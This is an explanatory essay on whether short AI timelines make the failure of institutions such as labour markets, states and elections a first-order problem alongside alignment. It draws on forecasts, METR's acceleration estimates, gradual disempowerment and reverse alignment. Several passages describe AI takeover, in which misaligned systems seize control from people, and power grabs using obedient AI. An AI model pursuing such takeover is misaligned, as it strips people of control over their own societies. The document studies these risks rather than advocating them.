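# Short AI timelines and the risk that institutions cannot adapt in time

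## What short timelines and structural failure mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Many people who expect AGI within a few years argue that markets, democracies and public institutions will not have time to adjust to it. They conclude that the failure of these systems is a first-order problem alongside alignment, the work of making an AI system do what its developers or users intend.

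Two camps accept part of this argument but reject its conclusion. One holds that if AGI is that close, alignment has to come first, because good institutions will be of little use if alignment fails. The other holds that people and organisations set the pace of change, however capable the models are, so institutions have more time to adapt than the forecasts suggest.

### Arrival, takeoff and diffusion

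"AI is moving fast" can refer to timelines, takeoff speed or diffusion. A timeline is how long it will take AI to reach a stated level of capability. Takeoff speed is how fast capabilities grow once AI does much of AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes some economic models in which many years of progress at today's rate happen within months. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the laboratory into ordinary use by firms, governments and people. These three are easy to confuse, but each can change without the others.

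In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, revised its model. The expected arrival dates moved slightly earlier, but the chance of a very fast takeoff fell because the group added a step it had left out. A company must train a new AI model before it gains anything from better algorithms.

There was a small gap between arrival and diffusion that spring. According to the same group's notes, the AI company Anthropic was using its model Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public date of 7 April. The capability is best dated to February, though nothing had yet changed for a hospital or a tax office.

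AI takeoff can also outpace the spread of AI through the economy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI), quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies keep stronger models than they release and run them on vastly more computing power. He thinks the recent acceleration is visible only when one counts those internal models. People have long disagreed about how far such a speed-up would reach beyond the laboratories. While preparing its 2025 pilot survey of eight forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that some people expected automated AI research to transform the economy and others doubted that the effect would be so dramatic.

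Institutions therefore have different deadlines for adapting. An employment ministry has until AI diffuses through the economy, but a body meant to oversee the laboratories has only until takeoff, and it may have to act on models that the public has never seen.

### Structural risk and alignment

People usually sort AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the use of AI for unethical ends, such as faking video for political disruption. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in the chain of causes, the bad user or the faulty machine. They proposed a third, structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the incentives and environment in which people make decisions, and how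 those incentives in turn shape the technology.

One example of structural failure is the European railways of 1914. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. On a prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to cause and widen a war that many governments entered defensively.

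Zwetsloot and Dafoe test whether a danger is structural by imagining a less malicious user or a more careful engineer. If the danger would drop sharply, it came from misuse or accident; if it would stay about the same, it was structural. They compare it to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set it off. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, uses "structural" in much the same way, to mean that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

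Zwetsloot and Dafoe's clearest example involving AI is nuclear deterrence. If AI lets one state track another's submarines and missile launchers, the second state may fear losing its ability to strike back, which gives it a reason to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI system. Their other examples include monopolies, displaced workers and eroded privacy. Gradual disempowerment is a later and much larger idea of the same kind, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation.

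Alignment works on individual AI systems. Complete success would prevent many accidents but would do nothing about harms of the railway kind. For example, if a firm replaces its staff with obedient AI because its competitors have done so, there is no misaligned system to fix.

What looks like an accident can also have structural causes. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its rivals, and they felt pressed to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Similarly, a laboratory that releases a misaligned model because it is racing a competitor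 has both an alignment problem and a structural one. Anyone arguing for moving effort towards structural problems therefore needs to specify which ones they mean, and the problems that best support the argument are those that would remain if alignment succeeded.

Timelines matter for structural risks because the remedies take time. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think these risks usually call for new norms and institutions, which need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, the technical means to monitor those lines and the political means to punish anyone who crosses them. Within a country, they say, the biggest obstacle tends to be regulators' lack of money and competence. Between countries, no authority could impose a solution. They urged people to begin in 2019, "at a time of relative calm and stability", but didn't give a date by which the work had to be finished,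 as people with short timelines do.

Calling structural failure a first-order problem means claiming that preventing the failure of institutions such as labour markets, courts and elections deserves money, talent and political attention on the same scale as alignment. Few people in this debate deny that AI will strain these institutions, but the claim can be wrong even if the harm is real. The harm might be much smaller than that of an AI takeover, in which misaligned systems seize control from people. It might be easy to reverse, or nothing anyone does beforehand might help. A forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't settle any of these points, though people often infer the problem's priority from the date alone.

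### How the forecasts moved

Short forecasts gained support in early 2025, when the heads of several leading laboratories were speaking of human-level AI within a few years. That April, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, now at the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating computer programming to superintelligence, far beyond the best human minds, during 2027. Not all of them expected it that soon. Lifland explained in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman programmer was 2030.

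*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that both men moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that real progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the AI Futures Project put it at 70 to 90%. The group calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

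A small METR team studied Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October, using about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as a 1.9-fold increase in pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index that Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or of 3. It guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

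Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. It is therefore unclear how far the result carries over to messier work, which is most of what courts and ministries do.

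A doubling of progress is also a much bigger thing than a doubling of researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure in three steps:

- Capability grows through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If the computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 for uncertainty.
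- Better algorithms take both researchers' labour and experiments, and experiments need computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which makes it 4 to 9.
- The easy ideas go first, so holding the faster pace takes more labour every month. Cotra settles on roughly tenfold.

Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put the figure at about twelvefold. The equal weighting in the second step is a simplifying assumption, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. She says that naively extrapolating the trend implies superintelligence within a year. Whether progress would feed on itself in this way depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. But the same arithmetic also implies that, even inside an AI laboratory, ten times the labour produces only about twice the progress, because the other inputs do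 not speed up with it.

On 10 November, in an amended prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for progress accelerated by AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that meeting the threshold takes as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate, with automated research plausibly behind a substantial part of the gain. Either observing or expecting such a pace is enough, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expects of future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic has therefore announced an acceleration without claiming to have AGI. The acceleration may have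 begun earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already met the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not.

Forecasters reacted within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's numbers put the AI-driven part of the acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" is likely to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six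 to twelve months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also includes a section on the many people who remain sceptical.

### Why the dates lie so far apart

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute report, gives much later dates. In its survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert put AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which each group gave a median probability of 80%. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough estimate of a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of AGI before 2040, which implies roughly a 20% chance overall, even in this comparatively late forecast.

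Set beside a forecast of 2027, these dates look like a flat contradiction. Part of the gap comes from what each group is forecasting.

| Milestone | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI-accelerated progress, in Anthropic's policy | One year brings two baseline years of progress, plausibly with a substantial part due to AI | Met in November 2026, by expectation |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, from Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown |
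| AGI, from the Forecasting Research Institute | A commercially available system beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

The Superhuman AI Researcher could exist inside one company without being sold to anyone. The Institute's AGI must be on sale at an affordable price and able to do the work of tax lawyers and insurance adjusters as well as programmers, so its definition already includes some diffusion. The forecasts also assume different conditions, since the AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. The Institute's panel also answered half a year before METR published.

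AI progress was also outpacing the panel's forecasts. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 put the best model at software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability. While the survey was still open, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at three hours and six minutes.

Different definitions alone cannot explain a gap of more than twenty years between the forecasts. Anyone who accepted both would have to believe that about two decades separate an AI that can replace a laboratory's researchers from one that outperforms professionals in general at an acceptable cost. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thinks even five years is quite unlikely between the Automated Coder and an AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, once one accounts for AI also speeding up hardware research. Other specialists disagree, however. In *When AI Builds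 AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues report from a workshop on automated AI research that some observers see a possible rapid acceleration that could impair people's ability to understand and control AI, while others regard the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

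## The case that short timelines make structural failure a first-order problem

The argument is strongest when it runs through five premises:

1. AI changes what institutions have to do. A state that lives on taxes on wages needs other revenue if AI does the work. A country that relied on its soldiers to refuse unlawful orders needs another safeguard if machines replace them.
2. Institutions adapt at a roughly fixed speed. Elections, treaties and the training of officials take about as long as they did before AI.
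3. If AGI is only a few years away, there is less time left than the adaptation takes.
4. Some of the resulting failures last. A group that gains control of an automated army, for instance, may never have to give it up.
5. Aligning individual AI systems does not prevent these failures, because obedient systems can bring them about.

If all five premises hold, anyone who wants to avoid such failures has to start working on the institutions now, without waiting for alignment researchers to finish. The premises do not show whether starting early would help.

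Only the third premise is about when AGI will arrive. The others could all be true even if AGI were forty years away, but governments would then have time to solve the serious problem they describe. A short timeline makes that problem more urgent, but the other premises still need their own support.

People who argue about AI risk tend to disagree about claims like the third and fourth premises. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about extinction disagreed about forecasts and causes, but rarely about present facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree on the current state of the technology but differ on how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. OpenAI's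 Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate some jobs but differ on whether the labour market will correct itself without policy. The study analysed three debates, about extinction, jobs and human relationships, so it is only a loose guide to disputes about how quickly a parliament can act.

### A century of technology in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse, researchers at the AI strategy group Forethought, give the fullest defence of the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI that can do the work of human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They think AI will probably match the world's human research labour within two decades, and perhaps well within one. They define AGI as AI that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical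 tasks.

They start from research effort, the total amount of thinking that goes into new technology. The human part grows by about 4% a year. On the trends of early 2025, the AI part was growing at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold and each unit of it did about ten times as much work as a year earlier. While AI contributes little to research, this growth barely affects the total. Once AI contributes as much as people do, the total grows at close to the AI part's rate.

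Much of that growth is wasted because ideas get harder to find as a field advances and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Allowing for both, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that achieving a century's progress in a decade would require a 600-fold rise in research effort. Physical experiments and equipment can't speed up as thinking does, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to about 10,000-fold. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Research effort still rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches people, a thousand times the requirement.

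That margin consists entirely of extra thinking, which would add little if laboratories, clinical trials and factories held research back much more than the tenfold allowance assumes. The allowance is a guess. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress could be uneven, with mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation together supplying a century's worth while particle physics stood still. This preserves the headline figure, but a century of progress in mathematics and software would make different demands on a government than a century that also brought new weapons, medicines and factories.

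To show how such a pace would affect decision-making, the two authors imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. People walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty newly independent states write their constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts about 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

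Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and far riskier course. His remark is the closest thing to evidence in the thought experiment. It is one participant's judgement in hindsight, but he had watched the options change as the days passed.

The danger comes from some things speeding up more than others. If everything ran ten times faster, including people, history would follow the same course. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the danger with a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology develops as it did after 1925 but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People have the same discoveries to deal with and a tenth of the time to understand them, argue about them and agree on a response.

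Even with AI advice, institutions could stay slow because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, human brains work at a limited speed and institutions follow fixed schedules. One of their examples is the American approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against Covid-19. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held the key advisory meeting almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is a rule that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. But the rule would explain only about half of the wait, and a legislature could shorten the notice period. Institutions are slow partly because of laws, which people can change in advance, and partly because people need time to read, discuss and trust a result.

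In a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill expected companies to hand work over to AI quickly and governments to lag behind because of worries about privacy, procurement rules and the legitimacy of letting AI make political decisions. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Congress could sit around the clock in shifts. MacAskill thought this was possible but unlikely to come close to what the situation would require, and agreed that getting consent for such a change would probably take too long. On this account, the second premise requires only that institutions speed up much less than the technology does.

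The clearest case for the fourth and fifth premises is a dictator with an automated state. Dictators today depend on officials, soldiers and police, who can desert them. A civil service and an army of AI systems that follow the dictator's orders would remove that check, and the better aligned the systems were with the dictator, the more secure the regime would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse use such cases against the "all or nothing" view that either alignment fails and humanity loses power for good, or it succeeds and AI then solves the remaining problems. They answer that someone might seize power with AI of middling ability, before any superintelligence exists to help, and would then own the superintelligence once it was built.

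They claim that compressing a century of change into a decade would create problems of its own, for which people can prepare. They do not claim that this would be worse than a century of change at the usual pace, since faster medical progress and growing wealth would arrive along with the dangers.

### Influence that rests on being needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arrive at lasting structural failure without assuming that anything happens fast. They use "alignment" more broadly than most writers, for the degree to which any system, including an economy or a state, gives people what they want. Their argument has six claims:

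1. Economies, states and cultures at present serve people fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
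5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift away from human interests together, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

People influence the economy explicitly through strikes, boycotts, donations and refusing to work for industries they dislike. Their implicit influence, through working and spending, is much larger and harder to notice. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and for over a century workers received about 60% of its income. Someone who buys a cup of coffee benefits from the work of farmers, shippers and baristas who mostly act in their own interest. They serve the coffee drinker because he has money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work instead, firms have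 no reason to pay people, and then less reason to produce what people want.

The state works in a similar way. Citizens control it explicitly through elections, but governments also need them to pay taxes, serve in the army, staff offices and obey most laws without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed states to extend education and political rights. They say authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in schooling and the rule of law, which helped turn both places into democracies after two generations.

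The best evidence Kulveit and colleagues give for the third claim is the "rentier state", a government that lives on oil or similar revenue. It depends less on taxing its citizens, so it can more easily ignore them and buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A government living on taxes from AI companies might do the same. The comparison has limits, since even an oil state needs people to guard its palaces and run its ministries. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove this dependence as well.

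The fifth claim matters most for anyone designing a remedy. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. That would repair the economic damage, but citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. They would have to protect their interests through politics instead of the economy, and their political influence is weakening for similar reasons.

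Under the heading "Governance Gaps", Kulveit and colleagues list among the reasons firms will adopt AI that it may develop faster than regulators can adapt. Employers of people must deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while employers of AI face few equivalents. The longer regulators take to close this gap, the greater the incentive to replace people. They make a similar point about culture. Societies slowly learned to recognise mass spam and online radicalisation, and AI could produce new forms of manipulation before people have learned to resist the old ones.

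These passages describe things that would make disempowerment quicker or harder to resist. None of the six claims depends on them or on short timelines. The first two claims describe the world as it is, the next three describe what happens as AI takes over human roles, whether over five years or fifty, and the last describes where this could end. Kulveit and colleagues write that people could lose their influence without any single transformative advance in AI. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a version of this process in which human capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. Those figures come from the model's assumptions and not from the record of any real government, so they show only that a slow version of the argument is coherent.

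Speed also matters because people have leverage to protect their position only while others need them. A strike hurts an employer who cannot run the plant without the strikers. Taxpayers can bargain with a government that needs their money, and protesters can worry a government whose police might refuse to charge at them. The legal right to vote lasts longer, but a government that needs nothing from its voters has less reason to respect the result. People therefore have to use their leverage to secure their position before AI replaces them. A country that votes every four years would hold five elections if AI took twenty years to replace its workforce, but only one if it took four.

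More elections would help only if voters saw a reason to act. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise in the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete. If that is right, workers would feel most prosperous when they had the most power to demand new rules. A slow transition gives people longer to respond but may also alarm them less.

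On the fifth premise, Kulveit and colleagues state that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough, because the drift can continue while every system does exactly what its owner asks. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes their conclusion.

### Late policy and "reverse alignment"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, centers his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* on the mismatch between how fast AI advances and how fast political institutions act. He compares these institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. He says AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies in four years. If the trend lasts another year or two, he expects "a country of geniuses in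 a datacenter". Congress, by contrast, can take several years to pass a law, and Amodei fears that even the measures now winning support are "at least a year out of step" with AI.

He covers five areas of policy: public safety, the economy and taxes, scientific innovation, the power of the state over citizens, and geopolitics. Adapting slowly does a different kind of harm in each. For the most powerful AI models, he wants new compulsory testing like that for aircraft, with a government able to block a release. For medicines, adaptation would instead mean loosening regulation, because a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline and he expects a flood of AI-designed drugs to jam it.

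Amodei also explains why Anthropic did not ask for binding rules earlier. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real risks. The company therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. If people can design the right rules only after a danger has become visible, institutions can't use some of the time before AGI to write them, even if timelines are long. General preparations, such as collecting data and training officials, are less affected.

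Weyl, Evans and White, in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026), share much of Amodei's concern but object that essays like his list areas that need "reimagining" without examining what that would involve. Glen Weyl and Chris White work at Microsoft Research, and James Evans is a sociologist at the University of Chicago. Their objection is a little unfair to Amodei, who proposes wage insurance, outside testing of models and limits on autonomous weapons. But he says much more about which policies to adopt than about how schools, courts and workplaces would have to reorganise.

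They call the missing work "reverse alignment", which means redesigning institutions, norms, skills and rules so that a society can use AI safely and share the benefits widely. Without it, they foresee three kinds of failure. Firms could reorganise work faster than people can retrain, bargain or move, so that output grows without making people more secure. Text, images and code could become so easy to produce that nobody has time to check them or answer for them. And governments could become far better at monitoring people while rights of appeal stayed the same. A perfectly obedient AI system could contribute to any of these failures, which is why the three authors call alignment "a two-sided problem".

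*Reverse alignment*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and finds it plausible that wrong institutions combined with aligned, advanced AI would probably lead to worse outcomes. According to RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment*, Weyl told an event in August 2026 that social investment in adapting to AI was "minimal" compared with capital spending on the scale of the railways. The contrast is easy to believe, though he gave no figure for social investment.

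Weyl and colleagues rely mainly on history to show that adaptation is slow. Industrialisation, electrification and the internet each required decades of deliberate investment in training, law and the organisation of work. If adapting to AGI takes as long, and AGI arrives when Amodei expects, nobody could complete the programme in time. Weyl and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They give no date for AGI and plan for the coming decade.

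Some of their own cases also went faster than the yardstick suggests. The governments of Taiwan and India both made large changes well within a generation. In Taiwan, protesters occupied the legislature in 2014 over a trade deal with China, and civic-minded programmers developed new tools for public consultation. By the Covid pandemic, the same network was publishing live maps of where to find masks. India gave more than 1.3 billion people a biometric identity and brought hundreds of millions of them into the financial system. But this rapid change also created new forms of exclusion, as failures in the identity checks denied food rations and pensions to some of the people who most depended on them.

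### Did short timelines bring people to the subject?

Interest in these questions grew in 2025, while prominent people were forecasting AGI within a few years. Those forecasts were part of the reason for MacAskill's interest. When 80,000 Hours asked why he had turned to preparing for AGI, he said that he had "really changed" his view on timelines and now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had earlier written sceptically about the idea that the present is an unusually important time. He changed his mind because people who reasoned from the mechanics of a trend had predicted Covid, solar power and AI better than those who expected the world to carry on as usual.

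MacAskill gave other reasons in the same interview. In 2012 and 2013 he had attended seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and thought the discussion too speculative to have much effect. The discussion proved enormously influential, and he hoped that early work on neglected problems could do the same again. He also thought the subject suited a philosopher. In his October 2025 essay, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he argued mainly that the AGI-related problems outside technical alignment and biological risk are together at least as important as those two, and that few people work on them.

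Amodei also gives speed as a reason, and says he thinks a year or two remains. But he explains the timing of his essay by two developments that had already occurred. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could threaten the security of banks and infrastructure, and the public had turned against leaving the industry unregulated. Both made politicians more willing to act, whether or not they believed a forecast about AGI.

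The other authors do not rely on a date for AGI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that slow, incremental progress is dangerous enough, and they published in January 2025, before AI 2027, the best-known short-timeline forecast of that spring. Sahoo writes about a timescale of decades. Weyl and colleagues start from the gap between the speed of AI and the speed of institutions, and from how little anyone spends on closing it. They would worry about that gap whether AGI were three years away or fifteen.

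Attention also does not seem to have simply followed the forecasts. AI 2027's lead authors pushed their dates back during 2025, and MacAskill was still pressing the case that October. One writer's persistence is weak evidence, and authors do not always know or state what moved them. The record suggests that short timelines drew at least one influential person to the subject and gave others a reason to hurry, but that much of the thinking developed independently of them.

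### Will adaptation come in time?

Whether a short timeline is dangerous for an institution depends on four quantities. Adaptation time, L, is the number of years that the institution needs at its usual speed to make the required change. The speed-up, s, is the factor by which AI help or emergency conditions shorten this. Preparation time, P, runs from now until AGI. Transition time, W, runs from AGI until some bad outcome becomes hard to reverse. Adaptation comes too late if

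L/s > P + W

The numbers in the following table are an illustration. They are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of anything.

| Case | Time needed (L/s) | Time available (P + W) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long timeline, no speed-up | 10/1 = 10 years | 10 + 5 = 15 years | In time, with 5 years to spare |
| Short timeline, quick transition | 10/1 = 10 years | 2 + 3 = 5 years | 5 years too late |
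| The same, with a speed-up of 2 | 10/2 = 5 years | 2 + 3 = 5 years | Borderline |
| Short timeline, slow transition | 10/1 = 10 years | 2 + 15 = 17 years | In time, with 7 years to spare |
| Long timeline, but work starts only at AGI | 10/1 = 10 years | 0 + 5 = 5 years | 5 years too late |

AGI is two years away in three of these cases, but the institution clearly fails in only one of them. A forecast of AGI supplies only P. To conclude that institutions will fail because AGI is near, one must also show that the transition will be quick and that institutions cannot speed up enough to match it.

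The last case shows that a long timeline is no protection by itself. P counts only if the work starts before AGI. A government that does nothing with ten years' warning is in the same position when AGI arrives as one that had no warning. P also doesn't count while people cannot yet tell what to build, which was Amodei's difficulty in 2023.

The borderline case generously assumes that the institution works at double speed from the first day. If it speeds up only when AGI arrives, it completes two years' worth of adaptation in the two years before AGI and six in the three years after, for a total of eight of the ten required. To finish in time, it would have to work about 2.7 times as fast as usual once AGI had arrived. An earlier speed-up, whether from weaker AI systems or a sense of emergency, would help more.

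P and W can also move in opposite directions. For example, the AI Futures Project's August revision slightly shortened P but probably lengthened W by lowering the odds of a very fast takeoff. Someone who reads only a headline about earlier AGI might therefore miss an improvement in institutions' prospects.

The value of W depends on the danger. For a coup carried out with moderately capable AI, it could be zero or negative, since the outcome might become irreversible before AGI exists. Gradual disempowerment should take longer. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who puts a 50% chance on people slowly ceding control to AGI in a way that leads to human extinction. Critch places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, and the last human deaths between 2040 and 2050. This is one person's guess, and control would be beyond recovery well before the last death, but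 it implies that W is years rather than weeks.

Those who would put alignment first mostly dispute s, because they expect that an aligned superintelligence could help people redesign institutions so quickly that L would hardly matter. They add that an AI takeover has a shorter W than any other danger, so it needs attention first. Those who think that people and organisations set the pace dispute W, which they expect to last many years. If L is ten years and there is no speed-up, a transition of more than eight years would be enough to prove them right, even if AGI is only two years away.

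## The case that short timelines put alignment first

Some people who expect AGI within a few years agree that institutions are slow but still want alignment to come first, for two reasons. An AI takeover could happen before gradual disempowerment gets very far, so takeover needs attention sooner. And if AI systems reliably serve the people who own them, those people could use them to keep their power and repair their institutions. The first reason depends on how soon AGI arrives and how fast takeoff is, but the arrival date doesn't affect the second.

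### Which danger comes first

If takeoff is fast and diffusion is slow, a takeover comes before gradual disempowerment. A takeover needs only some capable, misaligned systems, which a fast takeoff could produce inside a laboratory within months, whereas gradual disempowerment needs thousands of firms, ministries and households to replace people with AI, mostly through separate decisions.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, concludes from this order that work on gradual disempowerment should be left for later. It argues that by the time anyone notices an AI takeover, or a coup by people using AI, it may be too late to respond, and whoever is behind it will be fighting off resistance. Gradual disempowerment would happen in plain view, so people could study it as it happened, and they would have far more powerful AI to help them respond. If literally everyone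 were losing power, everyone would also have a strong reason to stop it. The essay is a set of rough notes written after a couple of days' thinking.

People who argue for starting early on institutions disagree. They think that once people can see the problem, they will no longer have time to fix it. Leaving the work until AGI arrives is safe only if institutions can finish adapting during the transition. An institution that normally needs ten years to adapt would have to work five times as fast if the transition lasted two. Powerful AI might make that possible, but people would have less bargaining power by then. The word "gradual" doesn't help much, since one reader may take it to mean more than ten years and another may think five is enough.

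Google DeepMind also leaves structural risks out of its safety plan, though for a different reason. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They use the last term much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe do, for harms that no change to a single person or system would have prevented, and they include gradual disempowerment. Their plan covers only misuse and misalignment. They explain that structural risks often each need a separate solution, and that many of those solutions involve new norms or institutions that an AI developer is badly placed to create. They are dividing the work more than ranking the risks, and they call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work.

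Their assumptions about time make the omission more serious. They find it plausible that by 2030 there will be AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They also find it plausible that automated research will set off runaway growth, which would leave "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. For technical dangers that nobody can yet foresee, they propose waiting for better evidence and using AI to speed up safety research in step with everything else. A laboratory can decide to do that itself, but it can't make a parliament deliberate ten times faster, so the people who are supposed to build the new institutions would have just as little time without the same way to speed up their work.

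Work on a later danger may need to start sooner if that danger takes longer to prevent. For example, if a takeover is possible in three years and alignment needs three years of work, researchers should start on alignment today. But if an institution will fail in eight years and reforming it takes ten, the reformers should have started two years ago.

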